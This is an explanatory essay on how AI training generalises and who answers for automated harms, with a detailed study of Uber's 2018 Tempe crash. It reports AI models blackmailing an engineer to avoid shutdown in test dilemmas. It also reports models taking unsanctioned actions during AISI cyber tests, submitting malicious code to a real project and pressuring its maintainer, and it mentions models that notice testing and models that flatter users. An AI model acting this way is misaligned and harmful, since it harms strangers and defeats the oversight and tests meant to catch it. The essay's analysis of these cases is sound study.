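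It is less clear what to do about the people on whom the models disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, suggests sending unstable cases to a doctor, which removed the measurable conflict among the models' remaining predictions. But doctors disagree about hard cases too, so this may only have moved the conflict. A doctor can at least order another test or tell the patient that the case is borderline. The study also raises the question of what a patient's informed consent means when an equally valid model would have given a different answer.

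Human decisions have always depended partly on luck, such as which caseworker is on duty. An applicant rejected by one caseworker can try again with another, but a bank's model will probably reject the same application every time.

### How far training carries over in language models

No training set can cover everything people might ask a chatbot, so its developer relies on *generalisation*, in which the model carries what it learns in some situations over to others. If a developer trains a chatbot to refuse requests for fake product reviews, the examples fit a general concern for honesty and a narrow rule about reviews equally well. The two would lead to different behaviour when someone asks for a misleading job reference.

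In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that examples of good behaviour alone can fail to determine which values a model adopts. They first trained models on documents discussing a written statement of how the model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models that received identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the statement discussed in the earlier documents. The developer could therefore influence a model's values by explaining what the examples were for.

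*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved in ways the company had not wanted in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, while in the dilemmas the model could act through software tools. Where the training gave no guidance, the model seems to have fallen back on patterns in the text it first learned from, which included science fiction about dangerous AI.

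Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
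| More examples with reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging, because giving advice in a chat is quite unlike the test. The model trained on advice also did better on an automated audit of other kinds of misconduct. Training on scenarios close to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misconduct on separate audits. That can leave a developer worse off, because most of the problem remains but the test no longer detects it.

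The method also depended on details that an outsider would probably overlook. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution for the model. When the researchers left out that step, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent, almost as high as with no extra training.

Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents that portrayed AI behaving well or badly. The effects tended to disappear after the model was later trained to reason, and they did not extend to more realistic tests. However, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their own documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The two teams used different models and documents, so both may be right. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' inner workings, wrote in *Interpretability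 team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey's remark is a general judgement without figures, while Kutasov and colleagues measured particular methods on older models. Some methods can work well even if most attempts don't. Developers can apparently shape a model's behaviour far beyond the situations in its training data, but they can't yet tell in advance which training will have that effect.

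### What the testers chose and what the models did

In July 2026 good behaviour failed to carry over during research at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff were measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. They had given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters to find out what the models might do for someone who misused them. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

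Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

The testers had chosen to give the models internet access and to leave out filters. According to Cyber Daily, AISI admitted that it had also set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers had not told the models not to deceive people, because they thought that models with alignment training might not need the instruction. All this gave the models an opportunity to attack a stranger's project, but nobody had asked them to do so.

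AISI replayed the scenario for a follow-up post in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A model can therefore give the right answer about an action and still take it, which is a reason for caution about training on advice, even though such training worked in Anthropic's experiments. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay but more often said they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

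Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", but a model can't pay compensation or lose its job. Only the people who trained the model, set up the test or approved the arrangements can answer for such an incident.

### Many hands, and the person nearest the machine

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called *the problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software, which large teams build, often from parts that other companies wrote. She also criticised the habits of treating bugs as inevitable and of blaming the computer.

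Sometimes the blame falls on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who serves as a *moral crumple zone* takes the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing emergency.

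### Uber's crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report describes the decisions behind the crash in enough detail to examine each one.

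The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle or an unknown object, changing several times | Not moving, or travelling along the next lane |
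| 2.6 | A bicycle | Not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Directly in the car's path; began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that pedestrians crossed this way, because it trained its operators to look out for them. People had chosen both of these rules, although nobody chose to misclassify Herzberg.

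Uber programmed the system to delay braking for one second whenever it detected an emergency. This gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when the delay began. Uber was worried that false alarms could make a car brake violently for no reason. Choosing the delay meant judging how harmful each kind of error would be, as setting a decision threshold does. If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a crash after the delay, the system was designed to slow the car only gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

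The delay may have mattered less than the four seconds before it, although it attracted much attention. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that, under that limit, braking without the delay would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to between 30 and 35. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds ahead and avoided the crash.

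**Disabling the factory brakes.** The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its brakes would have prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the others. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reached a similar conclusion with a real car and a dummy. By December 2018 Uber had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should take priority, and it could have done both before testing on public roads.

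Until autumn 2017, a second Uber employee sat beside the driver and took notes on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for the notes and removed the second employee, which let it run more cars. The driver now had more to do and no colleague to notice a lapse.

Uber had removed two backups, the second operator and the factory brakes. Backups are valuable because all of them have to fail before someone gets hurt. Suppose one operator misses 10% of hazards, a second operator misses 20% and the factory brakes miss 15%. If the failures are independent, all three miss the same hazard 0.3% of the time (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.15), compared with 10% for one operator alone. Two bored people in the same car may well fail together, so the true benefit would be smaller.

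**Overseeing safety.** Vasquez spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB regards this as a typical effect of *automation complacency*. People are bad at watching for rare failures, and they get worse at it as the system improves. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. The reviews it did carry out between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety, but had no experience in safety management.

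Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test its self-driving cars or explain how it would keep its operators attentive. California had regulated such tests since 2014 and required a permit. The federal government invited companies to submit safety reports but did not assess them. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB finished its report, other companies could still test there as Uber had.

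### Who was prosecuted

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, so that was left to prosecutors.

The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because it had worked with Uber on a safety campaign. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) confirmed this reason and found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The County Attorney gave no further explanation, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

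Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on a second phone. They argued that Uber shared the blame and that a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one person in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

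*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona law journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in that position to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded usefully to the alert, because it sounded only a fifth of a second before the impact. But the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to react. Vasquez therefore had more control than Elish's description suggests, and she knew the rule against using a phone. The case still resembles a moral crumple zone, because only the person in the driver's seat was convicted, while the people who had removed the backups faced no charges.

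### Working out who should answer

One objection to this account is that a long list of causes can excuse everyone. The operator blames the missing colleague, the managers blame the operator, and the state says it didn't build the car. If responsibility were divided equally among six parties, each would bear only a sixth, and a company could reduce its share by involving more people.

One party's failure does not make another's less serious. Either a working factory braking system or an attentive operator might, on its own, have saved Herzberg. Thompson held individuals responsible if they helped to cause the outcome and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. A practical version of his test has three parts: whether someone could have changed the outcome, what they would have had to give up to do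 so, and what they knew or could easily have found out.

| Who | What they could have done | Cost | What they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Watched the road | Almost none | The phone rule, and that the system could fail |
| Uber's software designers | Kept the record of an object's movements; allowed for people crossing anywhere | More development before road tests | Operators often met such pedestrians |
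| Uber's managers | Kept a second operator; checked the recordings; made the factory brakes usable | Wages, engineering work and fewer test cars | They had removed two backups, and some operators used phones |
| Arizona's officials | Required a safety plan and reviewed it | Staff time, and perhaps fewer companies testing there | California already required permits |
| Herzberg | Used the crosswalk 380 feet away | A short walk | A car was coming, but not that its emergency brakes were off |

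By this test Vasquez bears serious responsibility, but so do Uber's managers. They had more time to think than she did, and their decisions affected every car in the fleet. The software designers' responsibility depends on whether they could have delayed the road tests or only warned their managers. The NTSB's report does not name the people who made each decision, which would make a criminal case against any of them difficult. A regulator could still have acted against the company. Requiring companies to record who approved the removal of a backup would make it easier to identify individuals next time.

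The test also applies to behaviour that nobody chose. A bank may be excused for using the first model it trains if it has never heard that equally accurate models can make different decisions. But this research is now well known, and a bank can check for the problem by comparing a small set of models, so a bank that doesn't check is taking a risk with other people's loans. OpenAI was in a similar position after the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because its staff had discussed the danger but had no test for it.

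AISI's testers could have blocked the open internet, but the test would have been less realistic. Before July 2026 they could say they had not expected models with alignment training to attack strangers. AISI has since published what happened, so the next team to run such a test without restrictions will not have that excuse.
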